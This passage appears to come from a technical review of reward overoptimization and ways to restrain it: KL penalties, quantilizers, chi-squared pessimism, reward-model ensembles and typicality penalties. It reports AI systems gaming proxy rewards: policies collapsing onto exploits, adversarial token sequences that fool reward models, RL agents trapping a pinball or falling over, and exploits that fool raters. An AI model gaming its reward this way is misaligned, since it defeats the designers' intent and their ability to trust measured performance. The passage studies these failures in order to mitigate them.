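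The limit also offers little protection against exploits that the reference already produces fairly often, or that it produces too often because it imitates a trusted policy imperfectly. If an exploit has a reference probability of 0.2, a policy that always chooses it has a divergence of ln(5), or 1.6, compared with 2.3 for always giving the careful response. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this kind of failure in language-model training, where a model under standard penalties can collapse onto a few shortcuts that exist in the reference and abandon other valid ways of reasoning, because this form of KL divergence does not penalize dropped responses. In a stress test with β raised to 1.0, the penalty acted on all departures alike. The table shows a corresponding effect in our example, where β = 1 gains almost nothing over the reference.

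### True reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of how true reward changes with KL divergence. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, then optimized language models against the proxies.

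The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

- for best-of-N sampling, d · (a − b · d)
- for reinforcement learning, d · (a − b · ln d)

The number a describes the early benefit of optimization, and b describes how fast overoptimization erodes it. Both depend on the proxy model. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000.

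Gao and colleagues also tried several strengths of KL penalty. At a given divergence from the reference policy, the penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping training earlier. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. It fits the theory, since the KL solution gets the most proxy reward possible at its divergence, and its formula does not include the true reward.

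Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on scores from an AI judge, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. Other restraints may work better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward policies that change little when their parameters change slightly, on the theory that the reward model is more accurate for such policies. It reports better results than a KL penalty in several kinds of language-model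 training, and finds that periodically resetting the reference policy also leads to such policies.

Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The learner sees M pairwise comparisons, and its policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from a reference that knows nothing about the rewards. They prove that

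gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches roughly ln(pM), further divergence cannot raise this limit, so the safe distance from the reference depends on the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 24%.

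Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew in line with √(ln M) for proxy models of three sizes, although ln M fit nearly as well in some settings. Best-of-N sampling and the exponential formula of the KL solution gave similar results.

The mathematical limit is especially unfavorable to novel responses because it assumes that rewards are independent. Under that assumption, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, so the learner's best guess for the reward of every unseen response is the average. Real reward models generalize from one response to another, and the limit does not account for what they learn that way.

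### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what a KL penalty can guarantee in general. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and find that the guarantee depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme errors.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability e^(−t) in a light-tailed case and 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case. A new policy raises this probability to 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. Responses with rewards above t then contribute at least 1 to the average proxy reward. The change requires the following KL divergence:

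| t | New probability of a reward above t | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As t grows, the required divergence approaches 1 if the tail is light but shrinks toward zero if it is heavy, because very large rewards are then not rare enough for the penalty to outweigh them. With a heavy tail, a policy that earned a reward above 10,000 once in a thousand tries would add at least 10 to its average reward, at a divergence of only 0.02.

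The heavy-tail half of the theorem generalizes this construction. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward ends up no better than the reference's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. No positive β rules out these policies. The theorem proves that they exist, not that training will find them, and Kwa et al. consider it more likely that the divergence would grow along with the reward.

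In the light-tail half, the true reward V and the error X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit. The average true reward of the optimal policy then grows without limit as β approaches zero. This follows from the KL solution because exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so the optimal policy favors high true rewards just as strongly as it would without the error. If V and X both follow a standard normal distribution under the reference, the average true reward is 1/β and the average proxy reward is 2/β. Half of the proxy gain then comes from error, but loosening the penalty always raises the average true reward.

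Independence is a demanding condition, and the four-response example violates it because the only error falls on the only worthless response. Errors can make a proxy misleading even when they average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all responses with very high proxy scores are mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for still higher scores does not find the excellent responses.

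To see which half applies in practice, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores on the chat model's text. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, but still consistent with a light tail.

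Random samples seldom contain extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found had a modest reward and was extremely unlikely under the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

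The true reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, which should not have happened if the errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because optimizing for large errors also produces features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

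In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising reward scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. When they then trained with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed.

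In a second experiment, they left the scores unaltered and trained a policy to search for token sequences that exploit a reward model, including sequences that look like nonsense to a reader. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Penalties that grow faster with the probability ratio, including a relative of the chi-squared penalty, gave steadier results in both experiments. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore not stay light-tailed once a policy optimizes against it.

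Capping the proxy reward rules out heavy tails, and a checker that awards only 0 or 1 is already capped. But an error of just 1 is enough for the exploit in the four-response example. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can distort the objective when the true reward has a heavy tail. For instance, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid losses beyond the cap.

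## The case for limited selection: quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more likely an exploit can become, whatever its score, while a cap on the proxy reward limits the score itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of that work, describes the method as a formal version of "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains the intuition behind such methods, which is that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the behavior the designers wanted.

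### The definition and the main bound

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a combined reference probability of q. If the last action would exceed that total, only part of its probability counts.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities counted.

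At q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the reference policy can produce.

The third step divides the counted probabilities by q so that they add up to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

π_q(a) ≤ π_ref(a) / q

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and suppose for now that this is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

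E_π_q[c] ≤ E_π_ref[c] / q

The average hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is thus at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer does not need to know which actions have hidden costs. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. If human researchers would try this once in a billion cases, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behavior would do so at most once in ten million.

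The probability ratio in this bound also measures coverage in offline reinforcement learning. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that such ratios control how errors measured on the data carry over to an optimized policy. A quantilizer keeps the ratio at or below 1/q for every action.

### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal for a designer who knows very little. Suppose the designer knows only that hidden costs are never negative and that they average at most k under the reference policy. Take any rule for choosing actions, and let t be the largest factor by which it multiplies any action's reference probability. In the worst case, the entire hidden cost falls on that one action. The cost then averages k under the reference policy and t · k under the rule, so the most that the rule can guarantee is

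average proxy reward − t · k

Among all rules with the same t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest proxy reward. It multiplies the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by t until they sum to 1. So for every other rule, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good.

A rule that sometimes takes an action the reference policy never takes has no guaranteed limit on its expected cost, because a cost on that action would not affect the reference policy's average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this is a problem for methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to demonstrations. If the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has a reference probability of zero.

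### The four-response example

In the example, the careful response and the two rare ones have a combined reference probability of exactly 0.1. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore chooses among these three and drops the ordinary response.

| q | Ordinary | Careful | Novel good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.520 |
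| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.196 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.541 | 0.539 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.760 | 0.660 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The true reward peaks at 0.696 when q is 0.1. It falls to 0.5 at q = 0.002, where only the two rare responses are left. The gap between the last two columns is the average hidden cost. In every row it equals 0.001/q, the most that the bound allows, because the exploit is the only response with a hidden cost and its probability always grows by the full factor of 1/q.

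A KL penalty reached a true reward of only 0.578 in this example, because its best setting, β = 0.09, made the exploit 111 times as likely and the careful response only 4 times as likely. The 0.1-quantilizer made both 10 times as likely. Yet the quantilizer has the higher KL divergence, at 2.3 compared with about 1.3. KL divergence is an average over responses, so it can stay low while one rare response becomes far more common. Best-of-N sampling, which roughly approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/N, came much closer to the quantilizer's true reward, at 0.68.

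KL penalties are also optimal, but under a different assumption about errors: they give the best guarantee when the designer can bound the average of exp(c/β) under the reference policy. That average becomes very large if even a few responses have large hidden costs. For the four responses and β = 0.09, it is about 68, although the average hidden cost is only 0.001. A quantilizer is the better choice if the designer believes the proxy is accurate on average but may be badly wrong in rare cases.

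The cap limits good discoveries as much as it limits exploits. At q = 0.1, the novel good response appears once in a hundred tries, and the quantilizer's gain comes almost entirely from giving the careful response more often. Making the novel good response appear half the time requires q = 0.002, but then the exploit appears the other half. Similarly, if the reference policy would find a certain proof once in a billion attempts, a 0.001-quantilizer finds it at most once in a million.

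### When the proxy can also underestimate

Taylor's theorem assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey drops this assumption and works with the implicit reward, which is the true reward minus the proxy reward. It is negative for an exploit and positive for behavior better than its proxy score. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. Intuitively, a teacher may leave things out of the reward formula but must then demonstrate them properly.

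What the designer can guarantee depends on which errors are possible:

| Possible errors in the proxy | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Underrates by at most c, overrates by any amount | Quantilizer | its average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Overrates by at most c, underrates by any amount | Imitation or full optimization | the larger of (demonstrations' average proxy reward − k) and (highest proxy reward − c) |
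| No limit in either direction | Imitation | demonstrations' average proxy reward − k |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's result. The guarantee weakens quickly as c grows. In the four-response example, k is 0.001, so a 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed at least 0.706 − 0.01 = 0.696 if the proxy never underrates a response. If the proxy might underrate responses by up to 0.1, the last term subtracts another 0.9 and the guarantee drops to about −0.2, which is useless when the lowest possible reward is 0. The ordinary response might be worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, and this underrating could offset severe overrating in the top-scoring tenth. The reference policy would then look fine on average, but the quantilizer would keep the overrated responses and lose the offsetting benefit. Imitation would still guarantee about 0.52.

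In the second row, losses are limited but hidden benefits are not. Carey shows that any rule can be split into a part that imitates the demonstrations and a part that does something else. In the worst case, all the hidden benefits come from options the second part never chooses, and everything it chooses loses the full c. The rule then earns a weighted average of what the two parts earn, so it can't beat the better of imitation and full optimization. If the designer of the four-response system knew that the proxy never overrates anything by more than 0.3, always choosing a top-scoring response would guarantee 0.7. But the proxy overrates the exploit by 1, so full optimization guarantees nothing and imitation is the better choice.

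When errors have no limit in either direction, any departure from imitation can be disastrous. A policy that differs from the demonstrators' takes some action more often than they did and another less often. The first action might have an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit, and these could have cancelled out in the demonstrations.

Carey's theorems matter for novelty because a proxy can fail to measure the good in behavior as easily as the bad. In the traffic example, average speed doesn't measure whether drivers leave room for others, so selecting the fastest tenth of human driving could lose that courtesy. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor identified a related weakness, which is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. They also miss discoveries that the proxy underrates. A 0.1-quantilizer would never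 choose the novel good response if its proxy reward were 0.4 instead of 1.0.

### Tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that an optimizer could exploit:

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step until the car reaches the finish | 901 |
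| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Duration of the run plus distance traveled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q (as low as 0.01) and trained a neural network to imitate those demonstrations. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a standard reinforcement-learning agent that maximized the proxy.

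The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the maximizers in every environment.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's abstract reports that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true when the baselines are the maximizers but only partly true when the baseline is imitation.

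The quantilizers also did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee, which is the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Of the three, the theorem applies only to Video Pinball, where the true reward can never exceed the game score, and there the quantilizers did worse than imitation. Carey notes that the theorem describes an ideal quantilizer, which a network trained on a limited number of demonstrations only approximates. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not even reliably raise the proxy reward, so those networks were poor quantilizers. One reason may be that the top 1% of 380 demonstrations is only about four games, compared with 38 runs in Hopper. Forward lean was also correlated with better performance among the human players in Hopper, so selecting for it tended to select good runs.

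### A few bits of selection

Much of the debate about quantilizers has taken place in forum posts, which GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* lists. In one from 2021, the user itaibn0 argues that a q-quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer with n bits of output can specify roughly 2ⁿ strategies. The best of these makes up about one part in 2ⁿ of all random strategies, so a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ does at least as well. Conversely, if strategies are randomly generated in a fixed list, one in the top 1/2ⁿ will almost certainly appear within the first few times 2ⁿ entries, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to give its position. The user concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found this unsatisfactory.

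The equivalence is sound, but it is much less worrying if the reference policy is better than random behavior. Nearly all random motor commands would make a coffee-making robot twitch, so a quantilizer based on them would need an extremely small q to make any coffee. Suppose instead that people steer the robot by remote control and succeed half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer based on their behavior would do better than they do with only two bits of selection, and it would only do things that a person might have done. In the four-response example, q = 0.1 amounts to 3.3 bits, whereas selecting the novel good response takes about 10. Each additional bit doubles the limit on hidden cost.

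Even two or three bits of selection can be too many if the exploit is common. In *The murderous shortcut* (2024), Thomas Kwa concludes that a quantilizer is not enough when most successful plans for a goal are unsafe. If the exploit in the example had a reference probability of 0.05, it would fill half of the top tenth.

### Long plans made of ordinary steps

The bound applies to a single choice. A system that quantilizes each of a plan's T steps separately can make the whole plan (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, that factor is about a million.

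Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and its reference policy decides by flipping a coin. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No trade is more than twice as likely as under the reference policy, yet the trades could together write any program, including a dangerous one. A quantilizer that chose each trade separately would have no reason to write such a program, but a limit on each step does not rule it out.

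The designer can quantilize over complete plans instead, which restores the bound but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a task has 1,000 independent steps, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Choosing each step from its top tenth gives an average score of 0.95 per step. Choosing the whole plan from the top tenth of plans gives only about 0.52, because the reference policy almost never produces a plan in which most steps are excellent.

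Choosing each step separately is acceptable if the hidden harms of the steps add up. The total harm is then at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however many steps there are. The trading example violates this condition because all the harm comes from combining the steps.

A long plan might include building another AI system. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI answers that handing the task to a maximizer may be very unusual under the reference policy, and therefore unlikely. This answer works only if the people whose behavior forms the reference rarely delegate to optimizers, but software engineers do so routinely.

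### Choosing q

*Embedded Agency* compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the four-response example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.002 raises the proxy reward from 0.706 to 1.0 while the true reward falls. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking over several steps, says more generally that the right strength for a restraint is hard to judge, especially if the overseer can't detect reward hacking when it happens.

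Some theory supports limited selection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, some proxy improves on current performance if optimization is weak enough, no matter how little information a proxy can carry about the true reward. The theorem doesn't establish how weak the optimization must be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open whether a quantilizer could set its own threshold as it learns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a later method by Khalaf and colleagues that tunes the strength of selection but depends on an independent reward signal.

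Jeremy Gillen proposed in 2023 to decide how hard to optimize based on the proxy's measured reliability. The designer checks the proxy against examples of ordinary behavior held out of training, which gives a limit on its average error. Dividing that limit by q gives a limit on the error among the selected actions. Gillen then looks for the rule for choosing actions that has the highest true reward in the worst case these limits allow. As the proxy gets more accurate, the rule optimizes harder.

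If the limit is on the average absolute gap between proxy and true reward, the best rule is an ordinary quantilizer. Gillen instead uses a proxy that gives a probability distribution over each action's value, and measures error by how little probability the proxy assigned to the correct value. The best rule then sometimes drops the highest-scoring actions as well as the low-scoring ones, because their values are too uncertain. In the four-response example, this would leave only the careful response, with a true reward of 0.7, and rule out the novel good one. Gillen tested the idea only on toy problems, with an invented error limit.

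A follow-up project examined when limited optimization makes sense. Its *AISC team report* (2023) observes that a system with well-calibrated beliefs about the true reward should maximize the expected value of that reward. Limiting optimization therefore makes sense only if the designer has reason to distrust the system's beliefs.

Gillen's approach can work with modest amounts of data. Suppose people label 500 responses from the reference policy in the example and find no errors. The designer can then be 95% confident that the proxy is wrong on at most about 0.6% of reference responses, so the average hidden cost is at most 0.006. With q = 0.1, the guaranteed true reward is 0.706 − 0.006/0.1, or about 0.65, which is the highest guarantee for any q. With q = 0.002, the cost could be as high as 3, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

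But this calculation assumes that the labels are correct. If the exploit fools the raters, they will find no errors in 10,000 responses either. The apparent limit on hidden cost then falls to 0.0003, and q = 0.002 looks best, with a supposed guarantee of 0.85. If the designer lowers q to 0.002, the true reward drops to 0.5. A designer who had kept q at 0.1 regardless of the labels would still get the exploit in only one response in a hundred.

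## The case for conservative bounds on a learned reward

Best-of-N sampling approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/N, so drawing more samples loosens the restraint on optimization. Researchers have tried to make the selection pessimistic without retraining the language model. Some limit how far the distribution of selected responses can move from the reference policy, and others lower the scores of responses that look unfamiliar.

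### Why more samples eventually hurt

Huang and colleagues separate the benefit of extra samples from the harm. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, and let C be the coverage coefficient of the policy that the system would like to match. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, they prove that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ C/N + √(N · ε²)

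The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the desired policy would produce. The second term is the loss from overoptimization. Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as in a single draw, so the mean squared error on the selected responses is at most N · ε², and the average error is at most √N · ε. In the four-response example, ε² is 0.001, so this term is 0.1 at N = 10 and reaches 1, the whole range of rewards, at N = 1,000.

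Some N balances the two terms, but Huang and colleagues prove that on certain problems even the best N leaves a regret of about ε^(2/3), while a better method could reduce it to about ε. They attribute this to N setting both how widely the system searches and how conservative it is. The best N may also differ from prompt to prompt, and the developer has no direct way to find it.

### A chi-squared penalty at selection time

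Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to two separate settings. It aims for the policy that maximizes

E_π[ r̂(y) ] − β · D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref), where D_χ² = ( C(π) − 1 ) / 2

Here r̂ is the reward model's score and C(π) is the policy's own coverage coefficient. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the distance that Conservative Q-Learning penalizes. The solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{ 0, ( r̂(y) − λ ) / β }

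The number λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy drops responses that score below λ. Above it, the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The formula gives these results for the four-response example:

| β | Ordinary | Careful | Novel good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
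| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.274 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.561 | 0.555 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.715 | 0.690 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.862 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.741 | 0.672 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.392 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.882 | 0.578 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.69, close to the quantilizer's 0.696 and far above the 0.578 reached with a KL penalty. At β = 0.02, the careful response becomes about 10 times as likely and the exploit about 25 times as likely. The exploit's increase is much smaller than under the best KL penalty. The novel good response and the exploit are again tied in every row.

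Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, which has far too many possible responses. InferenceTimePessimism approximates it by rejection sampling:

1. It draws N responses, scores them and finds the λ at which their multipliers average 1.
2. It goes through a batch of N responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. A response with the highest possible score is certain of acceptance.
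3. It returns the first response that it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the reference policy.

With β = 0.02, the procedure accepts either rare response whenever it appears, accepts the careful response 39% of the time, and never accepts the ordinary one. It needs about 25 draws on average. Because it stops at the first acceptance, a budget of a million draws would barely change its choices. The number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/β, whereas with rejection sampling for a KL penalty it can grow exponentially with 1/β.

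Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough for this procedure to work,

regret ≤ √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

again leaving out constants. N does not appear in the bound, so extra computation cannot weaken the guarantee. The key step is that a policy's average error is at most √(C(π) · ε²), so a penalty on C(π) limits the damage that errors can do. A chi-squared penalty therefore suits a designer who knows the reward model's mean squared error, much as a quantilizer suits one who knows the average hidden cost. With β = ε/√C, all three terms are equal to √(C · ε²), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

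If the target in the example is the careful response, C is about 10 and √(C · ε²) is about 0.1. If the target is the novel good response, C is 1,000 and √(C · ε²) is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee is also only a lower bound on performance, and Huang and colleagues note that a system that beats it at a small N may still decline toward it as N grows.

### How the method compares with a well-chosen N

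Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on school math problems (GSM8K), competition math (MATH) and the math and chemistry parts of the MMLU exam, using four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's kept rising. At N = 8,192, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N ended 5.6% below the reference policy's accuracy and InferenceTimePessimism 0.9% above it. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did slightly better, gaining 13.1% compared with 12.4% for InferenceTimePessimism.

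InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve pairings of a test with a reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors it, because the researchers tuned its β but left N at 8,192. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in the same experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Block is a coauthor of both papers. Huang and colleagues offer a reason: their tests mark answers as either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case.

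Sriraman and Block also question the measure of success. They replace average true reward with win rate, which is how often a response beats one from the reference policy. They prove that if the reward model ranks most pairs of typical responses correctly, best-of-N with the right N is optimal by this measure, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. Too large an N still causes reward hacking, so they propose a variant that uses a different penalty and has a guarantee that does not weaken as N grows.

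Win rate is a natural measure when people only compare pairs of responses, but it barely reflects how much better a discovery is. In the four-response example, the careful response wins 95% of its comparisons with the reference policy, counting ties as half, and the novel good response wins 99.95%. An extra 0.3 of true reward adds only about five percentage points. Similarly, a disastrous response loses no more comparisons than one that is slightly worse than everything else. A developer who cares about rare breakthroughs or rare disasters therefore has reason to keep average true reward as the measure, and the case for the chi-squared penalty then still applies.

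*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to set the amount of pessimism separately for each prompt. In their analysis, strong pessimism wastes computation when very high scores are rare, but is necessary when many responses score close to the maximum. The method uses a sample of scores to estimate which case applies, then chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared. They report better results than fixed strategies on math, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. But the estimate depends only on proxy scores, and in the four-response example those scores would be the same if the exploit were a second breakthrough. High scores are rare there, so the method seems to favor optimism, although half of the top-scoring responses are exploits.

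### Penalizing disagreement among reward models

A penalty on each response can take the response's content into account. The older way to compute such a penalty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combine the models' scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

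Suppose that four of five reward models give the exploit a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 0. Its average is 0.8, which still beats the careful response's 0.7. Coste and colleagues accordingly do not count averaging as a conservative method. The second rule uses the lowest score, 0, so it rejects the exploit, and it would do so as long as any one model gave the exploit a low score. The variance is 0.16, so subtracting it once from the average gives 0.64, which is also below 0.7. However, if one model wrongly gave the novel good response a 0, both conservative rules would reject that response too.

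Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, note that every extra reward model in an ensemble takes memory and computation, and look for a measure of uncertainty that requires less of both. Yu and colleagues cite later work by Eisenstein and colleagues which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. This is probably because the models in an ensemble share some mistakes, as Afrin and Shihab's analysis of correlated judges would predict.

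### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar features

Yu, Wu and Block's method, which they call caution, needs only one reward model. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take a trained reward model and freeze it. The numbers that its tenth layer computes for a response serve as that response's features.
2. They train a second, simpler network to predict these features on ordinary responses from the language model. This step needs prompts but no human ratings.
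3. When the system has N candidates to choose from, it measures the second network's prediction error on each of them.
4. It subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and selects the candidate with the highest result.

The second network should predict well on responses like those it trained on and badly on others. Measuring its error takes about as much computation as scoring the response.

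In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote up to 512 answers to each question. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions, then also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. They compared caution with the reward model alone and with typicality alone, which ignores the reward and picks the answer with the lowest prediction error. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

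| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Typicality alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Caution (both) | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline in accuracy on GSM8K, and its peak was higher than the reward model's. The paper describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with N, though the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. The paper's reported 15.5% improvement is relative and compares caution's peak with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. With both at N = 512, caution leads by 9.6 points, or about 13% in relative terms.

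Typicality alone beat the reward model's best result on all three tests. Adding the reward to it, as caution does, raised the peak by 1.3 points on GSM8K but lowered it on the other two tests, so most of the benefit came from typicality. Even on GSM8K, the best setting in a separate comparison gave typicality four times the weight of the reward.

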